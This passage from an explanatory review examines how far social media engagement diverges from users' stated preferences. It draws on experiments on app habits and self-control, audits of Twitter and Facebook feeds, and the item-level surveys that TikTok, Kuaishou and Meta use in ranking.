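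One treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If each day's use depended only on what the apps offered that day, the difference should have ended when the payments did. The result therefore supports the habit explanation. It also shows an effect that lasts for weeks, which a method based on return visits could mistake for utility.

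People predicted the size of this lasting effect well, but they barely acted on it. Those who knew the payments were coming had a reason to cut back early, since a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of habit.

The other treatment tested self-control. It let participants set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. In most cases they couldn't override a limit once they had reached it. Setting limits was optional and earned no reward, but 78% of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. When asked, participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

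Some people want limits on their own app use, which is hard to explain if people always want what they choose in the moment. Someone with no self-control problem could put the phone down and would not need a limit. Misleading headlines don't explain this well either, because someone who was only disappointed by some of the videos would want better videos rather than a block on the app.

Allcott and colleagues use the two treatments together to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed 22 minutes a day, measured as the difference between randomly assigned groups. The 48-minute estimate is a prediction of how much use would fall in the long run if self-control problems disappeared, including the further reduction from weaker habits. It depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. Most of the alternative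 assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

People differ widely from this average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. For that 22%, time spent may be a reasonable guide to what they want. A platform that applied the same correction to everyone would misjudge what many users want.

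The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when screen time was unusually high and short-form video was less widespread than it is now. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own stated ideals, and the researchers think merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The experiment didn't change how any app ranked its content. It shows that people spent more time in these apps than they had planned, but not which posts kept them using the apps.

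People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform benefits its American users by $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, measured by how much people would have to be paid to give it up.

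### Social traps

Those benefit estimates also have a weakness, because the payment people would accept to give up a platform depends on whether everyone else is still using it.

Suppose a student values an evening with her friends at $10. Then the friends all join an app and make their plans there. An evening without the app is now worth $6 to her because she misses the plans and the jokes, and an evening with it is worth $8. She joins, and she would want at least $2 to give it up for a night, so by the usual measure the app benefits her by $2. But her evenings were worth $10 before the app existed, so she would pay up to $2 a night for it to disappear.

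Bursztyn and his co-authors looked for such traps in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using experiments with college students about TikTok and Instagram. They compared how much money a student would need to quit a platform alone with what the student would accept or pay if other students quit too. On average, users wanted to be paid to quit by themselves but would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to quit. The second answer is less certain because students had to imagine a campus without the app. Still, the social-trap explanation predicts this result, while neither impulse nor habit predicts that the answer would depend so much on other people.

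This kind of trap is hard to detect with almost any measure of what a user wants. The student in the example comes back every day, but she isn't acting on impulse, and a time limit that applied only to her wouldn't help. If a survey asked whether her friend's post about Friday was worth seeing, she could truthfully say yes, because without it she would have missed the party. A recommender could learn her reflective preference about every post perfectly and still not detect that she wishes the app did not exist.

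Traps and self-control problems can also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues did not model effects between users, but they note that if one person's use draws in others, individual self-control problems would raise total use by more than they estimated.

### The case against trusting what people say

Some people doubt there is much of a gap between what users watch and what they value. They think people watch what they like and the surveys are wrong.

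People sometimes give answers that flatter themselves, and the temptation model does not account for this. It treats a rating as a mixture of enrichment and temptation, so if people rate documentaries highly because they like to think of themselves as people who enjoy them, the model's estimate of enrichment will include the effect of their self-image.

Choices with real consequences are a better test than survey answers. In the baseline survey for the digital addiction experiment, more than half the participants said that they used their phones too much. Saying so had no consequences, but most also went on to set limits that blocked their own apps, and many gave up money to keep the feature. These choices are behavior too, so someone who trusts only revealed preference has to explain why opening Instagram counts as a preference when blocking it the day before does not.

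A skeptic can answer that the participants were trying to please the researchers. Carrera and co-authors showed earlier that people sometimes take up commitment contracts for that reason, or by mistake. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks, whereas the earlier study looked at a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who used the limits also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. A separate measure, based on how people valued the payments for reducing use, implied even larger self-control problems. The reply is good, although $4.20 over three weeks is only 20 cents a day. The evidence also concerns time spent in apps, so someone who would pay for a limit on Instagram may still overstate how much they value documentaries.

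Another objection is that people are poor judges of what they will enjoy. When they plan one thing and do another, the gap doesn't show by itself which choice was the mistake. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, in which customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them. The usual interpretation is that they planned to watch serious films and gave in to lighter ones, but they may have chosen wrongly when they filled the queue and rightly on the evening itself, when they knew how tired they were.

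Better evidence comes from what happens to people who follow their plans. In the digital addiction experiment, the group paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. The group with time limits scored 0.04 higher, which could have been chance. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. People who used the apps less didn't seem to miss much, which counts against the idea that they had misjudged what they enjoy when they made their plans. But they also gained little, less than one might expect if the time they gave up had been mostly worthless. People also predicted their use fairly well. The control group underestimated it by about 4%, far too little to explain the effect of the limits.

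The last objection is that calling someone's behavior a mistake is paternalistic. Anwar and colleagues answer that their recommender imposes no values and only chooses which of the user's two selves to serve. They suggest letting people choose at the start between this recommender and an engagement-based one, and they say that people in a two-self model would always reject the engagement-based one. That is nearly true by definition, because the self that chooses in advance is the planning self, but it doesn't show that the planning self is right. A man who works two jobs may plan to spend his evenings learning Spanish and find each night that he needs an hour of something silly, and it isn't obvious that his plan represents him better than what he does each night.

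The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. The participants in the experiment chose their own limits and could change them for the next day. A recommender that shows a student a dull video to send her back to studying for an exam relies on a guess about what she ought to be doing, and she may never find out. Even if the guess is usually right, she has no chance to correct it when it is wrong, for example when the exam is already over.

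## How far apart are engagement and stated preference?

In several studies, researchers asked people about individual posts and compared the answers with what an engagement-based feed selected or what people clicked. The digital addiction experiment instead measured time spent in apps.

### Ten tweets from each of two feeds

The most detailed comparison is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a site that pays people to take surveys. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participant then rated all the tweets in random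 order. One question was whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it on Twitter, and they could answer yes, no or indifferent. Many people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

| Share of tweets | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
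| Political tweets: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Political tweets: author seemed angry | 52.2% | 62.3% |
| Political tweets: hostile to the opposing side | 36.7% | 44.1% |

Overall, people preferred Twitter's engagement-ranked feed to the chronological one by 0.06 standard deviations. That amounts to wanting about 6.5 of every ten tweets instead of 6.3. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. Ranking by engagement therefore increased use but hardly changed the share of tweets that people said they wanted.

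The two feeds contained about the same amount of politics, but the algorithm picked angrier political tweets. Across all tweets, the engagement-ranked feed had 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the opposing side. It also left readers angrier (by 0.27) and with a lower opinion of their political opponents (by 0.17). Still, readers saw no anger in 74% of the engagement-ranked tweets, compared with 82% of the chronological ones. The algorithm could therefore do worse on politics and still be slightly preferred overall, because people liked its other choices a little better.

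A chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because it favors accounts that post all day. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and only 14 times in the engagement-ranked ones. Elon Musk appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the engagement-ranked ones. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which he denied. If the report was right, part of the difference between the feeds came from that boosting rather than from engagement.

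The audit also didn't record what participants did with the tweets. It compared their answers with a feed built from predictions of their behavior, and such predictions are unreliable for any one person. An unwanted tweet near the top may be one the user would have clicked and regretted, or one the system wrongly predicted they would click. Only the first case is a gap between behavior and stated preference. Random errors would not favor angry tweets so consistently, but systematic errors could, for example if the model was trained mostly on data from a small group of very active users.

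The participants were younger than Twitter's users in general, and 77% of them leaned left. The researchers collected the data a few weeks before Twitter first published its code. X has since replaced that ranking system and changed the weights, so the percentages may not hold for today's "For You" feed. Newer studies found similar patterns in content. The study of 715 X users mentioned earlier found that the feed favored posts at odds with their stated values. On Bluesky, a smaller network, researchers built an engagement-based feed that raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before an election, compared with a chronological feed, according to Northwestern University (2026).

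### Re-ranking by stated preference

Milli and her co-authors also simulated a feed ranked by what people said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, breaking ties at random.

Ties were common. The two feeds overlapped, so a typical user had rated about eighteen different tweets and said yes to about eleven of them. The new feed had ten places, so for many users it included nearly every tweet they had said yes to and mainly left out those they had rejected or felt indifferent about.

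The new feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, and people said its tweets made them happier. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not clearly differ in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

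This could mean that people want to hear only from their own side, or that they were rejecting hostility rather than the other side's views. The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's algorithm, which tended to choose hostile tweets, had chosen about half of it. For left-leaning users, the algorithm had also doubled the share of political tweets that leaned right, from 8% to 16%. A platform can choose from thousands of tweets and might find polite ones from the other side, but the audit can't show whether people would want them.

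People had said yes to more tweets than the feed could hold, so a second goal could decide which of the tied tweets to show. As a partial solution, Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the opposing side. The feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side.

### Race and religion on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied a different bias, the tendency to favor people of one's own group. They argue that it is stronger when people act quickly, so a system trained on quick reactions will learn more of it than people would endorse. In their model, the probability that a user engages with a post is

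P = logit⁻¹(u × (1 − b × g)),

where u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if the post comes from another group and 0 if it comes from the user's own, and b is the bias, which is larger for quick decisions. The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. For a post with u = 1 from the user's own group, P is 73%. For an equally valued post from another group, it is 69% if b is 0.2 and 60% if b is 0.6. A system that ranks by P will put the second post lower, and more so if it learned from hasty behavior.

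They first tested this in an online experiment in which 981 people chose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Half the conditions gave people five minutes, with a clock that counted in milliseconds, and half gave them fifteen. People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for people with more time. The researchers then trained a recommender on each set of choices. The one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, and the one trained on relaxed choices ranked them about one place higher.

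A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no statistically significant favoritism in either their rushed or their relaxed choices. The recommenders trained on those choices still favored the men's own group, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after relaxed ones. Agan and her co-authors explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which can expose a bias too small to see in the noisy choices. But an algorithm can also pick up a chance pattern in its training data, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the first.

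They then audited Facebook. In video interviews, 662 American users shared their screens and rated the friends' posts among the first 60 items in their feeds from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Posts that users wanted more tended to rank higher, but among equally wanted posts, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. In the same test with 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. The users' own ratings showed little or no such favoritism in either country.

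For 104 of the American users, the researchers also looked at the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on:

| Ten posts per user | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| Most wanted, by the user's ratings | 44.7% |
| First shown by Facebook | 50.5% |
| Most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

People could react only to posts that Facebook had shown them, so the last figure reflects both Facebook's selection and their own. Even so, their reactions matched what they said they wanted less closely than the feed did.

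The link to speed is less certain. Agan and her co-authors compared the feed with "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends, because users said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. They found no detectable racial bias in that list. But the two systems differ in many other ways. The two tests also controlled for different things, because for suggested friends the researchers asked how familiar the person was rather than how much the user wanted to add them.

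### Why party and race give different results

Ranking by stated preference would have made the Facebook feeds more racially mixed, but it made the Twitter feeds less politically mixed. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own party is partly a considered preference. That seems plausible, because a tweet's politics is part of what it says, whereas a friend's race has little to do with whether their posts are worth seeing.

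The posts also came from different sources. The Facebook study covered posts by friends, whom users had already chosen to connect with, while Twitter's algorithm added strangers' tweets, many of which were angry.

People may also be more willing to admit that they don't want to hear from the other party than that they don't want to hear from friends of another race, which is more embarrassing. Agan and colleagues tried to rule this out by not telling participants that the study was about race. When they asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. Deliberate concealment is also unlikely because a participant would have had to keep a running tally of ratings by race over dozens of posts.

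A platform that gave more weight to stated preferences might therefore show people more posts from friends in other groups and fewer from the other political party. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values political variety that users say they don't want.

### Twenty young adults build a feed

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media what they would put in place of an engagement-ranked feed. Each person first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content at most one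 coin. They judged quality mainly by ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites.

The researchers interviewed only people who showed this gap and analyzed 20 interviews, so the study can't show how common the gap is. They excluded only four of 38 otherwise eligible people for not having one, but the test made a gap easy to find. Participants could react to as many posts as they liked but had few coins to give, so someone who liked every post a little could react to all of them and still have few coins left for the ones they liked less. The instructions also encouraged people to respond quickly in the first task and think carefully in the second.

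In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. They put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most of the discussion was about balance and accuracy. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy, nine wanted informative posts, and five mentioned entertainment.

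Unlike the re-ranked Twitter feeds, these feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-based one. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 posts, and the participants were choosing for a fictional user. This made participants less likely to describe a flattering version of themselves, but it also meant they were judging what would be good for another person rather than what they wanted. People who think a young conservative should read both sides may not want to do so themselves.

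Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company wants people to stay on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. They said they wanted accuracy, but a system that asked them to rate individual posts would have learned a different preference.

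Interviews with 20 people can show how people reason about such trade-offs and where they get stuck, but they are poor evidence that others would prefer the resulting feeds. Most participants said their own feeds were more satisfying, but they had just spent part of an hour building them, and the alternative was a crude, unpersonalized ranking.

### What people think should spread

Opinion surveys show a wider gap than ratings of individual posts. Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, surveyed 511 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender and race. Respondents thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought the opposite about accurate, nuanced and educational posts. These views differed little by politics or amount of social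 media use.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million posts by news media and members of Congress. It found that users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about the poster's own side.

The survey answers are weaker evidence of what people want to see. Hardly anyone, even among people who share misinformation because they believe it, would say that misinformation should spread. The question was also about what should reach everybody, and someone may enjoy a cruel joke about a politician but still prefer that such jokes not go viral. In the Twitter audit, people judged actual tweets for their own feeds and wanted more than half of the political tweets that the algorithm had picked.

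Heltzel and Laurin (2024), in *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, studied real tweets from US senators rather than abstract categories. Among 6,135 tweets, those that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than those that engaged with them constructively. When asked, members of the broader public if anything preferred the constructive tweets.

The people who share a post may not be the ones who say in surveys that they dislike it, so a high share count doesn't show that people share what they dislike. Suppose 1,000 people see a tweet that insults an opponent. Of these, 950 dislike it and scroll past, while 50 love it and retweet it. A constructive tweet pleases 600 of the same people, but only 20 retweet it. The insult gets more retweets, although nobody has acted against their own preferences.

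In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) describe a "paradox of virality", in which widely shared content is often not widely liked. One of their explanations is that a few very active people do most of the sharing. They cite an estimate that about 0.1% of Twitter users share about 80% of the misinformation there. They also report that the small group who often interact with politicians on Twitter do approve of divisive posts.

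If this explanation is right, asking people to reflect before they click would achieve little, because the people who click already get what they want. It would be better to stop using the most active users' reactions as a guide to everyone else's tastes. Total likes and shares can't show how much of the gap comes from these users and how much from people who act against their own wishes.

### Where data are missing

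To separate those explanations, researchers would need to record what a person did with a post and then ask them about it. None of the studies above did so. The Twitter audit collected ratings but no data on behavior, while the Facebook audit and the interviews with young adults measured behavior on one set of posts and preferences on another. Platforms that survey users about posts they have just seen can make this comparison.

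The evidence is also mostly about politics and news, where the gap seems to be largest. The Twitter audit suggests the gap is small for other tweets, although it didn't separate them into topics such as sports, jokes and hobbies. Most participants in all these studies were American, and the audits and interviews excluded anyone under 18.

Short video is a more serious omission, because its ranking depends heavily on viewing time. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about their behavior on social media, streaming and shopping sites, and found that people think much harder about some actions than others, even on the same site. If the actions people think least about are the worst guide to what they want, the gap could be wider on TikTok than on Twitter in 2023, because letting a TikTok video play counts toward its score. It could also be narrower, since people who keep watching a video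 may be enjoying it.

None of these studies compare, item by item, what people chose with what they said they wanted in music, films or shopping. The gap might be smaller for purchases, which cost money and usually take more thought than liking a post. But shoppers also buy on impulse, and a recommender that learns from sales would need data on returns or later satisfaction to identify those purchases.

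## What happens when users are asked what they want?

Platforms can make the comparison that outside researchers could not, because they can ask a user about a post seconds after recording what the user did with it. An item-level survey is a question about one item that someone has just seen, such as "Was this video worth your time?" Cunningham and colleagues gathered staff from seven large platforms for their 2024 review, and five of those platforms were already using such surveys.

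Users' answers sometimes contradict their behavior. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. According to an internal analysis that the review cites, users rated the 1 or 2 percent of posts with the widest reach "good" less often than average and "bad" more often.

### From a few answers to a prediction for every post

Survey answers are far rarer than likes or views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou attaches a survey to about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of the surveys, which yields less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict how any user would answer about any item.

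Likes and other button presses come mostly from a small group of active users, so a survey shown at random is more representative. But the rules for when to show the survey can still bias the results. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This ensures people have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out videos they swiped away at once, which are probably the ones they liked least.

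The next step is to correct for who answers. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does it. A separate model predicts the probability that a user who sees a survey will answer it, and each answer then gets the weight

1 / P(user answers | user sees the survey).

Suppose that 200 keen users and 800 reluctant ones see a survey, and that half of the keen users and 5% of the reluctant ones answer. If 80% of the keen users and 50% of the reluctant users liked their videos, 100 of the 140 answers are favorable, or 71%. With the weights, each keen user's answer counts twice and each reluctant user's answer counts 20 times, which gives 56%, the correct figure for all 1,000 people.

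At TikTok the correction helped most with people who rarely answer. Yu and colleagues measured how often the model predicted a higher chance of dislike for a video that a user disliked than for one that a user did not. That figure rose from 71% to 85.5% among the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer, and from 74% to 77% over all answers. These tests cover only people who did answer, and someone who never answers contributes nothing. If people skip the survey because the video annoyed them, the weights will not fully correct for that either. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that reluctant users may tap an option at random, and such an answer may count 20 times.

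The platform then trains its model to predict survey answers. Meta's model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, takes the main ranking model's predictions, such as the chance of a like or a share, as inputs and learns which combinations go with a good survey answer. The survey answers substitute for the overall ratings that travel sites collect, since feeds don't have them.

One platform told Cunningham and his co-authors that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, which means that the predictions account for only 4% of the variation. A model could also predict answers better for cat videos than for politics. Weak predictions can still be useful when there are many videos to choose from. If the predictions and answers are roughly bell-shaped, the tenth of videos with the highest predictions will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in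 users' actual answers.

Finally, the platform adds the predicted answers to the ranking score. TikTok's formula is

final score = other scores + Σᵢ wᵢ × P(answer i),

where the other scores cover predicted likes, follows and so on. One TikTok survey asks whether users liked a video. Another asks whether the video is suitable for the platform and, if not, whether it is sexual, hateful, violent or simply uninteresting. Each answer can have its own weight, which the company has to choose, as it does for likes and replies. After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers that called a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

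Kuaishou uses the answers during training instead of adding a term to the score. If one network learned from both kinds of data in the usual way, the behavioral records would drown out the few survey answers. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters, which only survey answers can change. The main ranking network can use their output but can't alter them. The network minimizes

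error on behavior + λ₁ × error on survey answers + λ₂ × disagreement between the two parts.

The last term pushes the main network to rank videos in the order the survey answers imply. When a user opens the app, it uses only the main network's score, so nobody has to set a survey weight in the ranking formula. Engineers still choose λ₁ and λ₂, which determine how far the answers can move the ranking.

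### Facebook's interest survey for Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a model trained on users' answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, which Meta converts to yes or no for training. The model replaced rules that inferred a user's interests from past engagement. According to the paper's abstract (RecSys, *Wednesday Poster Session*, 2025), those rules relied on predefined clusters of videos and could fall into a feedback loop, in which people engage with whatever the system already shows them.

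Meta reported that its new model was better than its old rules at identifying videos that matched users' interests. Precision, the share of videos marked as a match that users agreed were a match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Recall, the share of real matches found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Social Media Today reported that the recommendations had gone from 48.3% alignment with users' interests to more than 70%, but this compares the old rules' precision with the new model's accuracy.

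These figures are consistent only if about 39% of the videos in the test matched the user's interests, which gives the counts below.

| Out of 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Marked as a match, but the user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Match that the method missed | 215 | 133 |
| Correctly marked as not a match | 416 | 456 |

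The survey model is clearly better than the old rules, but the rules were a very weak baseline. Marking every video as a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The percentages describe how well each method guesses users' answers, so they don't mean that 63% or 71% of the Reels people now see match their interests.

The live test is more informative about that. Meta modestly boosted videos with a high predicted match and demoted those with a low one. It also used the predictions earlier in the process to find candidate videos the old system would have missed. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved, but its post gives no figure.

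The change in ratings is good evidence that the method works, because the ratings came from viewers and not from the model. The change is modest in absolute terms. If 39% of ratings were high before, a 5.4% rise would bring them to about 41%. The engagement figure is surprisingly large for a ranking change. For comparison, OneRec, Kuaishou's whole new recommender, raised time spent in the main app by 0.54%. The engagement figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which actions Meta counted.

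Matching someone's interests is also a narrower goal than giving them what they value. A person recovering from an eating disorder might truthfully say that diet videos match her interests "a great deal" and still be better off without them.

### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a question about how likely users are to come back to the platform for "more posts like this". They compared it with the interest question and with "Was this video worth your time?" Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries. Unlike Kuaishou, they also asked about videos that people had skipped, and they weighted the answers to correct for who responded.

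The researchers first checked whether people understood the return question. In half-hour interviews with eight Americans, seven could consistently tell it apart from the questions about time and interests. The researchers then ran two standard tests from psychology. The first checked whether answers to the return question correlated with answers about time and interests, as measures of related things should, and they did (0.63 for time, 0.58 for interests). The second looked for differences, because two measures that correlate almost perfectly are redundant. For practical or emotional videos, such as lessons and do-it-yourself guides, the return question correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology or fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51).

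The survey answers shared little information with likes, watch time or any other recorded behavior. Bakhshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the survey captures something behavior misses. This is weak evidence by itself, because random answers would also share little information with behavior. Their interpretation therefore depends largely on whether the answers predict anything.

To find out, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would come back the next day. Its inputs were 28 days of the user's history, same-day activity, details of the video and some demographic data. They then added one survey answer. In the table, AUC is the chance that the model scores a random user who returned higher than a random one who did not.

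| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus likelihood of return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the return question made a statistically significant difference. Its five-point gain in accuracy is large for a single answer about a single video, perhaps because the answer partly reflects the user's habits. Someone who opens the app every morning will say "very likely" about almost any video, and someone who installed it out of curiosity may say "unlikely" about a good one. Such answers help predict who returns but reveal little about the video. The results for users with little history fit this explanation,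 because the platform knows least about their habits. For them, "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than likes, shares or comments did. To rank videos for one person, a platform needs that person's answers to differ between videos, and the comparison does not test whether they do.

The live experiment does, at least indirectly. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict p, the probability that a user would give a favorable answer about a particular video, and left out neutral answers because they made the predictions worse. The ranking score then changed as follows:

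- If p was above 0.76, the video got a fixed bonus.
- If p was below 0.38, the video lost β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the size of the penalty.
- In between, nothing changed.

They chose the upper cutoff so that 80% of the boosted videos would be ones users said they would return for. For demotion, they accepted a cutoff at which 60% of the videos would be ones users said they would not return for. Leaving aside neutral answers, users would have come back for about two in five of the demoted videos, although videos just below the cutoff were demoted only slightly.

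Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or three extra sessions in every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Negative signals changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36%, other negative feedback by 1.5% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. (The paper's caption calls these changes percentage points, but percent changes make more sense because sessions are a count.)

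So the survey did more to remove videos people disliked than to bring people back. It is uncertain how much of this came from the return question, because the prediction model also used signs of negative feedback as inputs. A model that predicted which videos users would report and demoted them might have achieved some of the same reduction without a survey.

### What a question chosen for retention measures

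The answer to "How likely are you to return?" is a prediction, which can differ from what the user wants. A smoker who wants to quit can truthfully say she is very likely to smoke tomorrow. Participants in the digital addiction experiment predicted their own phone use to within about 4%, yet most of them set limits to reduce it. They could have answered the return question accurately without revealing that they wished they used the apps less. A student who dislikes an app but opens it because her friends make their plans there could also accurately say she is likely to return.

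The question still has some merit because its wording, "more posts like this", lets people reject a particular kind of video. Returning tomorrow is also more deliberate than watching for another ten seconds. For users who have no trouble controlling their use, a forecast of whether they will return will often match what they want.

The way a company selects its survey question is another problem. Suppose it tries twenty questions and keeps the one whose answers best predict retention. "Do you have anything else to do tonight?" might do well, since people with free evenings come back. The chosen question may measure something users value, but the company cannot tell from this test, which only shows how well the answers predict retention.

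In Meta's comparison, the "worth your time" question added nothing to the prediction of next-day return, but it may be useful in other ways. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and his co-authors. A company that chose its survey by retention alone might have missed that benefit. The question may have failed to predict return for a technical reason. Workshop participants said that "worth your time" sets a low bar and that most people answer 4 or 5 on any five-point scale, which leaves little variation to learn from. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly flattering options, from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

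Small changes in wording can also change what people are judging. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked users whether a post made them angry than when they asked whether it would anger other people. Asking about other people can help when users are reluctant to admit their own reactions, but it requires them to guess how others would react.

This lets companies choose a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and his co-authors observe that a company can look for "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". A company that picks the wording to match a decision it has already made can't cite the survey as independent support for that decision, even though the answers come from users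 and demoting misinformation may be a good idea.

Agreement with behavior is no better as a test of a survey. Li and colleagues validated Kuaishou's survey by showing that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying and less with those they call unsatisfying. Some agreement is reassuring, since it suggests that people aren't tapping at random. But Kuaishou introduced the survey because behavior is an unreliable guide to satisfaction, and a survey that matched behavior completely would add no information.

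A better check would compare answers to several questions with evidence other than engagement or retention. A platform could ask some people the next morning whether they were glad to have watched last night's videos, and see which of the immediate questions best predicted their answers. It could also check whether people who have set a time limit on the app answer the return question differently. If they say "very likely" as often as everyone else, the question doesn't measure what they want.

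### Retention in the published tests

In 2024 Cunningham and his co-authors knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Several platforms had told them that at least one of their survey models correlated with it, and that others did not. Companies have since published several results:

| Source | Live test | Retention | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, TikTok | Long-term, length not given | +0.01% | Dislikes −0.81% |
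| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou, two settings | 7 days | +0.042% and +0.043% | Time in app +0.40% and +0.34%; "dissatisfied" answers −0.65% and −1.13% |
| Meta, Facebook Reels | Length not given | Improved, no figure | Engagement +5.2%; low ratings −6.84% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, a Meta platform | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030% | Reported content −1.36% |

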